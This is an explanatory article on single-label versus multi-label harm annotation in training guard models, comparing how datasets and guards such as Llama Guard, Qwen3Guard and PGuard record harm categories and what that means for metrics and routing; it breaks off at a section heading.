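# Single-Label and Multi-Label Harm Annotation in Training Guard Models

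## What are single-label and multi-label harm annotation?

A guard model is a classifier that checks the text passing between a user and an AI chatbot for harmful content. It runs outside the chatbot and can check each prompt before the chatbot answers, each response before the user sees it, or both. Most guards are language models trained on examples labelled by people or other models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reports about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses for Meta's guard of the same name, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports more than 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

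Most guards also name the kind of harm, and their training data has to record it somehow. Under single-label annotation, each harmful text receives exactly one category. Under multi-label annotation, annotators mark every category as present or absent, so one text can carry several. (Multi-label is easy to confuse with multi-class. A multi-class problem offers many classes of which one is right, as when a program decides which digit someone has written. Google, in its machine-learning course, keeps "multi-label" for problems where one example can belong to several classes.)

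The categories come from a harm taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm with a definition for each. Inan and colleagues add guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text within each category. No standard list exists. Llama Guard began with six categories and Qwen3Guard has nine, and they group harms differently. Llama Guard puts hate speech in the same category as violence, while Qwen3Guard puts it with insults and defamation. The number of harms counted in a text therefore depends partly on the list. A text that is both hateful and violent falls under one category in Llama Guard's list and two in Qwen3Guard's.

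### One prompt under two schemes

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, discuss the prompt "I hate my neighbor and want to harm him without getting caught". They find three of their fifteen categories in it: hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraudulent or deceptive activity (presumably because the speaker hopes to escape detection). Their list numbers the categories from 0 to 14. These three are numbers 2, 4 and 6, and number 14 means "none of the above". With 1 for present and 0 for everything else, the two schemes produce these rows:

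| Category number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single-label row shows the result if the annotator considers hateful or violent content the most salient harm. Another annotator could just as reasonably choose physical harm, which would move the 1 two places to the right.

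The zeros also differ in meaning. In the multi-label row, the 0 under category 7, adult content, means that the annotators considered that category and decided it did not apply. The 0 under physical harm in the single-label row means only that the annotator had already used the one available mark. A missing label is a category that applies to a text but that nobody recorded. The single-label row has two, and their zeros look the same as the twelve correct ones.

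### The verdict and the category

Both rows mark the prompt as harmful. The overall label, safe or unsafe regardless of category, is the verdict. A prompt is unsafe if any harm category is marked 1, so the labelling rule changes which categories appear in the data but not the verdict.

Some guards output only a verdict. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes a policy text listing 27 categories as part of its input but returns only a probability that the response is unsafe. Others predict the verdict and the harm category separately. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which checks a response while the chatbot is still writing it, has a separate output layer for each, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models.

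A guard can also derive its verdict from category decisions. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) train a classifier that has no "safe" output and labels a text safe when all seven harm categories are 0. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard with a safe-or-unsafe classifier and a separate harm classifier. Its final verdict is unsafe if either one finds harm, so a mistake about categories can make the verdict wrong. Adding the harm classifier raised the guard's score by 3 to 4 points on two sets of plainly harmful or adversarial prompts, but lowered it by 4 points on OpenAI's moderation test set.

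### Where "only one" enters

A limit of one category per text can enter at the annotation form, in the training loss or in the output format.

An annotation form with one category field limits the annotator to one category per text. Written instructions can have a similar effect even when the form allows several. For example, Llama Guard's guidelines reserve "criminal planning" for texts that fit none of the other categories, so a text about a violent crime is labeled only as violence.

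The training loss measures how far the guard's scores are from the recorded labels, and training reduces it. One common loss requires exactly one correct category per text. If annotators have marked several harms in a text, a developer who uses this loss must either keep only one label or divide the weight among them.

The output format is the last stage that can limit a guard to one label. A developer may program the guard to report only its highest-scoring category, or give it a template with room for one. This limit is easy to remove because the scores for the other categories may already exist inside the model, but labels that nobody recorded are harder to recover.

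### Softmax, sigmoids and generated lists

Before a classifier reports anything it computes a raw score $s_i$ for each category $i$, which can be any positive or negative number. Two formulas for turning raw scores into probabilities are in wide use. Softmax divides each category's share by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The results always sum to one, so no category can gain unless another loses. The sigmoid treats each category alone:

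$$\sigma(s_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

Either result can serve as a category score, the number a guard gives for one category and that its users read as the probability that the category applies. Suppose that a guard computes raw scores of 2, 2 and 1 for the three harms in the neighbour prompt, and −3 for each of the other twelve categories. These raw scores are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

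| Category | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or violent content | 2 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Physical harm | 2 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Fraudulent or deceptive activity | 1 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Each of the other twelve | −3 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

If a deployer counts every category above 0.5 as present, the sigmoids flag all three harms and softmax flags none, because softmax has split 97% of its probability among the three correct categories. Google's *Neural networks*, a page of the same machine-learning course, says that softmax is for examples that belong to exactly one class, and that a picture that might show both apples and oranges needs a separate yes-or-no classifier for each fruit. Softmax suits a verdict, since no text is both safe and unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues accordingly use softmax for their guard's verdict and sigmoids for its fourteen harm categories.

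Each formula has its usual loss. Softmax goes with categorical cross-entropy, $-\log p_r$, where $r$ is the recorded category. It reaches zero only when that category has all the probability. Sigmoids go with binary cross-entropy, which adds up a separate penalty for every category:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - \sigma(s_i)) \,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the 1 or 0 from the label row, and the row may contain any number of ones.

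A guard that is a full language model can instead write its answer as text. Llama Guard's first line is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas. The format allows several codes but doesn't give a score for each. Inan and colleagues derive a score for the verdict from the probability of the first word. To score a category, they run the guard again with only that category in its instructions, so scoring fifteen categories takes fifteen runs. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy*, a reference page for software that gives many guards a common interface, accordingly classifies Llama Guard's codes as "categorical" output and reserves "multi-label" for guards with independent scores or verdicts per category.

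None of these designs shows what the training data contained. A model with sigmoids, or with room for a list, may never have been trained on a text with two labels. Zaratiana and colleagues built their harm classifier to catch several harms at once, but the language model that labelled their training texts was instructed to assign one category to each. For the neighbour prompt, the sigmoid scores in the table have a binary cross-entropy of 1.15 against the multi-label row and 4.15 against the single-label row. The whole difference is the penalty for two correct answers that are marked 0 in the single-label row.

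The guards of da Cruz Filho and colleagues are the clearest case, because the paper reports label counts. All of them can output any combination of the seven categories. They learned from labels produced by a later version of Llama Guard. Of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the commercially licensed part of the data, 13 carried two categories, and the rest of the data had no labels with two categories. On a test set of 6,361 prompts, the guard that writes its answer as text never named two categories. The guards with sigmoids named two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, but the test set had no text with two labels either, so it can't show whether the extra categories were right. The paper calls its multi-label output "an interface rather than a demonstrated capability", a description that would also fit other guards.

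### Thresholds, precision and recall

The cut-off of 0.5 in the neighbour example is a threshold, the score above which a category counts as present. It isn't part of the trained model, so a deployer can change it without retraining and, with sigmoids, can set a different threshold for each category. Some systems add a rule for when no category passes. In that case, the guard of Zaratiana and colleagues outputs the highest-scoring category.

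Evaluators judge the guard's decisions by comparing them with labels they trust. Suppose that in a test set, 20 texts are hateful and 5 are fraudulent. The guard flags 16 texts as hateful, and 12 of those flags are correct.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it: 12 of 16, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of deserving texts that the guard flagged: 12 of 20, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum: 0.67.

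For fraud, the guard flags 2 texts and is right about 1, which gives a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.29. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, here 0.48. It gives the 5 fraudulent texts as much weight as the 20 hateful ones, so failure on a rare harm lowers the score even if the guard does well on a common one. Pooling all the decisions before computing F1 (micro-F1) would give a higher score of 0.60.

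Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the deployer lowers the threshold for hate and the guard now flags 24 texts, 16 of them correctly, recall rises to 0.80 and precision falls to 0.67.

A guard model's verdicts and categories can score very differently on these measures. The version of Llama Guard that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used as their labeller blocked 73.6% of the harmful prompts in their full test set, and 99.3% of what it blocked was harmful. On the part of the test set with the most even spread of categories, its macro-F1 over the seven categories was 0.556. Choosing the right category is harder than detecting harm. They conclude that a system that only needs to allow or block text can rely on the stronger verdicts, while one that must explain which policy a text broke has to depend on the weaker category labels.

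### Blocking, routing and reporting by category

An operator who blocks everything unsafe can ignore the category and will block the neighbour prompt under either labelling scheme. The scheme can matter when an operator blocks only some categories. For example, a crime fiction platform might allow hateful and violent language but block anything that looks like a plan to injure a real person. If its guard has learned to give only one category per text and labels the neighbour prompt "hateful or violent content", the platform will let the prompt through.

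Routing depends on the category as well. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) writes its verdict first, so the surrounding system can act at once, and then adds the violated categories and other details. These help the system decide whether to stop the response, replace it with a refusal, or let the chatbot continue with general safety information only. Zaratiana and colleagues also intend their categories for policy-specific routing and audit logs. With a single label, the neighbour prompt reaches the team that handles hate speech but not the team that handles threats of injury.

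In a single-label report, the prompt adds one to the count for hateful content and nothing to the counts for physical harm and fraud. The counts add up to the number of harmful texts, which makes them easy to chart. But the bar for physical harm shows how often physical harm was the category chosen, and a regulator or safety team will probably read it as how often physical harm occurred.

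## How often do harms overlap, and how does the labelling form change the answer?

Overlap between harms is visible only in data whose annotators could record more than one harm per item. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a large dataset of this kind, with 333,963 judgements of question-and-answer pairs in which a chatbot responds to a deliberately provocative question. About 70 paid annotators compared the pairs with 14 harm categories and called a pair safe only if none applied. The dataset has 99,734 distinct pairs, so each received more than three judgements on average.

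*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the counts per category. Leaving out the 148,892 safe judgements, 185,071 unsafe ones remain:

| Category | Marks | Share of unsafe judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 47.9% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 66,721 | 36.1% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 17.4% |
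| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 16.3% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 26,778 | 14.5% |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 10.0% |
| Privacy violation | 16,517 | 8.9% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 5.5% |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 7,617 | 4.1% |
| Misinformation about ethics, law and safety | 4,243 | 2.3% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% |
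| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,735 | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1.2% |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to 169% because the annotators made an average of 1.69 marks per unsafe judgement, or 312,266 in total. Kou and colleagues found a similar average, 1.6 per text, with their fifteen categories.

These totals determine the average but give only a range for the share of unsafe judgements with two or more categories. That share is at most 69%, which it would reach if nobody marked more than two. If some annotators marked three but nobody marked four, it is at least 34%. The true figure probably lies between those two. It applies to provocative questions rather than everyday traffic, where harm of any kind is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts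 from OpenAI's users and hateful threats in 0.017%.

Some categories overlap much more than others. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the frequencies of two yes-or-no marks and $p_{12}$ is the frequency with which they occur together, their correlation is

$$\frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The correlation is 0 if the marks are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With the counts in the table, a correlation of 0.408 means that about half of the judgements marked for discrimination are also marked for hate speech (49% if the correlation covers all judgements, 53% if it covers only the unsafe ones). If the marks were independent, the share would be only 9% or 16%, respectively.

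### Two harms, or one harm under two definitions?

A text can have two labels because it contains two harmful things. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) gives the example of a video that combines a hateful narration about women with footage of someone punching women. The narration is hate, the footage is physical harm, and either would be harmful without the other.

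But one act can also fit two definitions. The instructions for BeaverTails annotators list money laundering under both financial crime and organised crime, so advice on laundering money can receive both labels. The violence category also covers help with crimes that involve no physical force, which is how Ji and colleagues explain its correlation with non-violent unethical behaviour. Those two categories are the largest in the dataset, so much of its overlap may come from how the categories are defined.

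Other lists have overlap built in because some categories fall within others. OpenAI's moderation model scores five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence. Its public test set of 1,680 examples uses the same taxonomy. A call to kill everyone in an ethnic group would be labelled as hate, a hateful threat and violence, whose definition includes threats, even though it makes a single threat. Jigsaw, the Google unit known for its data on toxic comments, has a similar hierarchy. Jo and colleagues list its kinds of toxicity as severe toxicity, obscenity, insult, identity hate and threat, and a severely toxic comment is toxic by definition. In both datasets, the raw share of texts with several labels would overstate how often people combine different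 harms.

Apart from these subcategories, Markov and colleagues designed their categories to be as mutually exclusive as possible, so that annotators would face fewer ambiguous cases.

If an annotator records only "hateful threat", a one-line program can add the missing label "hate", because every hateful threat is hateful. But if an annotator records only "hate" for the video about women, a program can't infer from that label that the video also contains violence.

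*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) describes 19,422 YouTube videos labelled with one or more of six categories: information harms (such as conspiracy theories), hate and harassment, addictive, clickbait, sexual and physical harms. Ten trained students judged 77.8% of the videos harmful, and their most-used category, clickbait, has a share of 17.7%. If that is a share of all videos, the six categories together can have at most 106 labels per 100 videos, or about 1.4 per harmful video. Overlap would then be lower than in BeaverTails. Six broad categories also leave less room for one act to fit two definitions.

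### What changes when the form changes

Depending on the labelling form, annotators choose one category from a list, tick all that apply, or answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category. Single-choice forms have been common in hate speech research, where most annotation methods assume mutually exclusive categories, according to *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021).

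A tick-all-that-apply form lets annotators choose more than one category, but an empty box is still ambiguous. The annotator may have considered the category and rejected it, or may have stopped reading after the first tick. Survey researchers say respondents "satisfice" when they settle for a good enough answer like this instead of weighing every option. If the form asks a yes-or-no question about each category, the annotator has to answer "no" to reject it.

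In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how much the labelling form affects the labels. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to label tweets on one of five forms. Everyone read the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech, and a tweet could be both. Three annotators labelled each of the 3,000 tweets on each form, which produced 44,900 usable judgements.

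| Form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

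The tick-all screen produced the fewest marks in both columns. The share of tweets marked as hate speech was a quarter higher on the form with the highest share than on the form with the lowest, although the tweets and definitions were the same. Satisficing, where annotators do just enough to get by, would produce this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that the extra marks are correct, because these tweets have no agreed right answer.

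A single screen doesn't always lower the counts. In a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, summarised by Kern and colleagues, annotators found the most offensive language with a single screen. They found it in 40.0% of tweets, compared with 35.4% with two screens when hate speech came first and 33.8% when offensive language came first. The corresponding figures for hate speech were 41.3%, 46.6% and 39.3%. A developer can expect the form to change the counts but can't predict the direction from these two studies.

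None of the five forms in the 2023 experiment forced a single choice. The tweets came from a dataset whose original annotators had to choose between hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues considered that rule too restrictive and discarded the original labels, so the experiment compares ways of collecting several labels and doesn't measure the effect of allowing only one.

The differences between forms also affected classifiers trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each form and tested each version on labels from all five forms. For offensive language, the version trained on tick-all labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. For hate speech, the tick-all version scored in the middle of the range.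 They suspect that the tick-all screen is the most common form in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

Many guard developers now have language models do the labelling, but models are sensitive to the form too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 task designs. The models judged offensive language and hate speech in one request or in separate ones, saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and either did or didn't state their confidence. Asking about both categories in one request, with offensive language first, raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.7 percentage points on average and the share labelled hateful by 2.3. In the human experiment, putting both categories on one screen had lowered both shares. Showing models six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points.

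The models' estimates had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 points across the task designs, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five human forms. Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed, so a developer who only reruns the same request is unlikely to notice the variation between designs.

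The list of options also affects what annotators can report, even if they can tick as many as they like. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, with an optional comment box. In the 5,372 comments, annotators often gave reasons that none of the options covered. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, at 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images the annotators had not rated as harmful.

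### Annotators who choose one category anyway

Annotators may give one label even when they are free to give several. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, report this from Cisco, which sells software for detecting harmful AI conversations. They wrote a very detailed definition for each category (the one for harassment is over 300 lines long) and had four people label 392 conversations with these definitions. Language models from three companies labelled the same conversations. The comparison covered three categories, and this is how often three people or three models failed to agree unanimously on whether someone was trying to cause or obtain that kind of harm:

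| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda then examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found two recurring human errors. Annotators flagged content that sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the written rules. They also treated the task as single-label, for example by marking a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime when both applied. Cisco calls the second error "single-label triage" in its summary of the research.

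The 91 cases include both errors, so triage can have changed at most 7.7% of the 1,176 majority answers (392 conversations in three categories). Triage probably explains part of the large gap for non-violent crime, a broad category similar to several others. There was less to disagree about for hate speech because the conversations came from a benchmark that has no hate speech category.

Some of the advantage that Berlin and Swanda credit to models over people may come from the labelling form. The models read one definition at a time and answered yes or no, while the people had the whole taxonomy to apply. A person who saw only the definition of non-violent crime would have had no other category to put the conversation in. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it is moving its whole safety taxonomy to labelling by models.

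### The practical case for one label

Many moderation teams want each conversation to have a single label. One label is quick to assign and easy to check, and the text goes to one review team, which knows it is responsible for the case. A developer with a fixed budget can also label more texts, which helps because rare harms are hard to learn without many examples. Annotators spend less time with each text, which matters because repeated exposure to harmful material can damage their mental health. They might also agree more often if the guidelines specify which category takes priority when two apply.

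How much money single-label annotation saves depends on the multi-label form it replaces. Jo and Wojcieszak paid 544 crowdworkers $2 each to label 25 videos with one or more of six categories. The median task took 18.37 minutes, or 44 seconds per video, and the pay came to 8 cents per video. Most of that time presumably goes into watching the video, and ticking a second category adds very little. Asking about each category separately is more expensive. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, putting just two categories on separate screens raised the maximum per annotator from 50 screens to 100. A separate screen for each of BeaverTails' 14 categories would mean 700 screens for 50 texts. Cost is therefore a good reason to avoid a separate screen for every category, but hardly a reason to avoid a form that lets annotators tick all the categories that apply.

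Fatigue may have the same effect. When annotators in that experiment went through all their tweets twice, they found less of whichever harm they labelled second. Offensive language fell from 59.0% to 54.4% and hate speech from 33.5% to 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest tiredness as a possible reason why the second round of labels looked worse. Annotators answering a long series of yes-or-no questions might therefore miss some harms.

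Each text must be routed to one destination, but a deployer can still keep all its labels for training. The form can let annotators tick every category that applies and then mark the main one. The deployer can also rank the categories after labelling, so that any text marked for physical harm goes to the threats team first.

The usual agreement figures aren't comparable between forms. Suppose two annotators read the same text and each tick a different one of 14 boxes. On a choose-one form, their agreement is zero. On a tick-all form, they agree on 12 of the 14 boxes, or 86%, because both left those boxes empty. Kappa, which corrects for this, is −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Because shared empty boxes inflate plain agreement rates, Markov and colleagues used F1 instead when they audited annotators. They calculated it for each category from ten texts that annotators had marked and ten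 to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

The available comparisons mostly favour asking more questions. For the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, annotators decided directly whether a pair was harmful, and the researchers disagreed with them so often that they rejected every batch. After a switch to 14 specific categories, agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, although training and frequent meetings must have contributed. *Annotating for Hate Speech (2020)* describes a pilot study that split 24 annotators between two schemes. Those who answered yes or no for hate speech reached a kappa of 0.54. The others answered narrower questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority group, and the labels derived from their answers reached a kappa of 0.69. Both studies show that extra questions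 needn't reduce agreement, but they compare several narrow questions with one broad verdict, not with a choose-one list of categories.

The kind of harm and the annotators' training seem to affect agreement at least as much as the number of labels allowed. All of MetaHarm's annotators could choose several categories. The trained students agreed on 87.4% of cases for addictive harms but only 58.8% for hate and harassment, with a kappa of 0.76 for the categories overall. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.78 among three runs of GPT-4-Turbo and 0.21 among three crowdworkers. Limiting annotators to one label would not have solved the difficulty of defining hate or the crowdworkers' lack of training.

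A single-label form would also have introduced a new source of disagreement. If 40% of harmful texts contained two equally prominent harms and annotators chose between them at random, two annotators would match on only half of those texts. Their agreement could not exceed 80%, however well they understood the categories. A priority rule, such as always choosing hate over physical harm, would remove this limit. Every annotator could then give the neighbour prompt the same label, but the annotations would omit physical harm.

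## Which open guard models and datasets record only one harm?

Open guard models differ in how many harms their training data can record for each text, and a model's output format doesn't reliably indicate that number. Llama Guard can output a list of categories, but its annotators assigned only one to each text. Some guard models from 2026 also use training data with only one category per text, assigned by language models. Other developers allow several categories per text but don't report how many texts have more than one.

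### Llama Guard's category field

For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then filled in four fields for each pair: whether the prompt was safe, whether the response was safe, and a category for each.

| Category | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
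| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | 581 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Total | 13,997 | 13,997 |

Both columns add up to 13,997, the number of prompts in the dataset. A prompt with two categories would be counted in two rows, making the total higher than the number of prompts. In BeaverTails, by contrast, the category counts add up to far more than the number of unsafe judgements. The same check works for any dataset that publishes its counts per category.

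The paper's abstract calls Llama Guard's task multi-class classification, which fits the labels, since each unsafe text has one category. A later passage describes the output format as accommodating multi-label classification, which fits the template's comma-separated list, but no correct answer in the training data listed more than one category. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct answer is "unsafe" followed by a single code, for criminal planning. During training, Meta also varied which categories the instructions listed, but this could only remove a code from an answer, not add a second.

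Recording only one harm per prompt can leave small categories with even fewer examples. Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, which left about 125 prompts about weapons and 67 about self-harm for training. Whenever an annotator labeled a request for an illegal gun as violence, the weapons category lost a potential example.

### A category for whatever is left over

When two categories apply but annotators can record only one, they need a rule for choosing. Llama Guard's guidelines, for example, reserve "criminal planning" for texts that fit no other category.

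The rule settles only conflicts that involve criminal planning, which are five of the 15 possible pairs among the six categories. The guidelines give no order for the other ten. For example, a request for help building a bomb to attack a mosque fits both "violence and hate" and "guns and illegal weapons", which covers explosives, so the annotator has to decide which matters more.

Even the five settled pairs can be ambiguous. The guideline's examples of criminal planning are arson, kidnapping and theft, but most people would consider a kidnapping violent. Annotators might follow the example and choose criminal planning, or follow the rule and choose violence.

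This residual category holds 58% of the unsafe prompts and 58% of the unsafe responses. Its label is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only crimes that involve no violence, hate, sex, weapons, drugs or self-harm. A deployer therefore can't rely on it to find every text that involves planning a crime. Adding all the texts under violence and hate wouldn't solve the problem, because that category also contains slurs and hateful remarks that involve no planning.

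A fixed rule has the advantage of making omissions predictable. If annotators follow it, they leave the criminal planning label off every text that also fits another category, and they never omit another category in favor of criminal planning. When annotators choose freely, they can omit either label.

### GLiGuard: many outputs, one label

Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, a public dataset with human judgements of whether prompts and responses are safe, but no harm categories. They used GPT-4.1 to add categories. For each text that people had judged unsafe, they gave the model the text and the human judgement and asked it to assign one of 14 categories. They labelled safe texts "benign" without using the model.

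Several of the 14 definitions overlap. Posting a stranger's home address fits "PII exposure", which covers addresses, and "privacy violation", which covers doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment). Sexual material about a child fits both "sexual content" and "child safety". GPT-4.1 had to assign only one label in each case, and the guard was then trained as if the other were absent.

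The paper doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was limited to one category per text. Allowing a second would have added little cost, because the model had to read each text anyway and would have written only a few more words. Cost is one of the better reasons to ask for a single label when the annotators are human. The paper describes the category labels as weak supervision because a model generated them.

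The evaluation doesn't measure whether GLiGuard finds second harms correctly. All nine benchmarks compare verdicts, and the categories affect the results only when they change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

### SafeAtlas-VL: three chances to lose a second harm

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger dataset, with 1,503,284 training examples for guards that check images as well as text. In each example, the guard judges an image, a user's request about the image, or a chatbot's response to that request. The dataset has 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories. Each example has one category, or "none" if it is clearly safe.

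Wang and colleagues limited each picture to one harm subcategory before any labelling began. To find relevant pictures in a pool of more than 200 million, they had GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 generate over 8,480 keyword phrases and scene descriptions, then measured how well each picture matched them. A picture had to score above 0.3 on at least one. If it passed for several subcategories, they kept only the best match. For example, a photograph of handguns next to bags of cocaine that scored 0.34 for weapons and 0.33 for drugs would enter the dataset as a weapons picture.

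GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o then labelled each image independently, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if the two models agreed. If disagreement about the category alone was enough to discard an image, as the description suggests, this step removed many images with two harms. If two harms are equally prominent and each model picks one at random, the models will disagree about half of these images, but they will usually agree on an image with one obvious harm. The dataset would then contain fewer overlapping harms than the original pool, and relabelling the remaining images would not recover the missing cases.

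The requests and responses seem to get their category from the picture. Wang and colleagues gave the picture's matched category to the model that wrote each request, and a different model checked that the request fit the category. A single match can therefore determine the category of four requests and sixteen responses. If a request about the weapons picture also asks how to sell the cocaine, its label can't also record drugs.

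Human reviewers checked 4,500 images, requests and responses and found 94.3% correct. But they checked only whether each item was consistent with its assigned category. A picture of guns and drugs is consistent with "weapons", so a missing label for the drugs would not have counted as an error.

The resulting guard can also output only one harm, because its template has room for only one, although the line is labeled "Categories". A separate classifier uses softmax over the 15 harms and "none", so it too treats the harms as mutually exclusive.

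### PGuard: one label per group

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that falls between single-label and multi-label schemes. The guard reads the internal activations of the chatbot it protects and can score a response while the chatbot is still writing. Its 29 categories are split into nine groups, such as hate speech, cybersecurity and data privacy. Each group has its own multi-class classifier, which divides probability among the group's categories (and presumably a "safe" option).

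The guard's scores for categories in the same group can add up to at most 1, but scores in different groups don't limit each other. The neighbour prompt fits "threats and intimidation" in the hate speech group and "personal safety" in the health group, so both categories can score 0.9. A message that insults and threatens someone fits "abusive curses" and "threats and intimidation", which are both in the hate speech group. If the guard scores them equally, neither can exceed 0.5.

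How much this matters depends on which harms share a group. Drug crime, weapons, theft and economic crime are all in the same group as illegal pornography, so a plan to pay for drugs with stolen money can be labeled with only one of its two harms. A plan to steal personal data by hacking can be labeled with both, because privacy and hacking are in separate groups.

Lin and colleagues also separate harms that occur in different parts of a text, by dividing each example into segments and labelling each segment for the relevant groups. A response that insults someone in one paragraph and threatens them in the next can carry both labels, even though the two categories compete. Segments can't separate the harms in the neighbour prompt, which is a single sentence.

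PGuard's training calculates the loss only for groups that have a label, so a segment labeled for hate speech but not for privacy doesn't train the privacy classifier. A single-label row would mark privacy as 0, and the guard would learn that it was absent. When Alibaba converted older datasets with one category per text, it avoided this problem only if it left the other groups blank rather than marking them safe. The paper doesn't report which it did, or how many examples have labels for harms in more than one group.

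### Qwen3Guard's vote

Qwen3Guard's labelling process suggests that each training text received only one harm category, although the model has nine categories and reports one along with its verdict. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen models labelled each text, and the team used the category that the models predicted most often. If three models answer "violent" and two answer "unethical acts", the label is "violent". The two minority votes may have identified a second harm, but the voting process discards them as if they were mistakes.

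The vote might have applied to whole lists of categories, which would still allow a text to receive two, but the evaluation makes this less likely. The Qwen Team presents its category results as a confusion matrix, a table of true categories against predicted ones. In the standard form of this table, each item occupies exactly one cell, so a text cannot have two true categories. Some of the test items came from BeaverTails, whose original annotators often marked several harms. The team relabeled the categories of these items by hand.

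The one-category limit is more awkward for "Jailbreak", one of the nine categories, which applies only to prompts and means an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions or safety training. People usually write a jailbreak to obtain something else, such as instructions for a weapon, so the labeller has to choose between the method of the attack and its purpose. GLiGuard avoids this conflict by treating jailbreaks as a separate task with 11 strategies. A prompt can then have both a strategy and a harm, although the training labels include only one of each.

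### PolyGuard's lists

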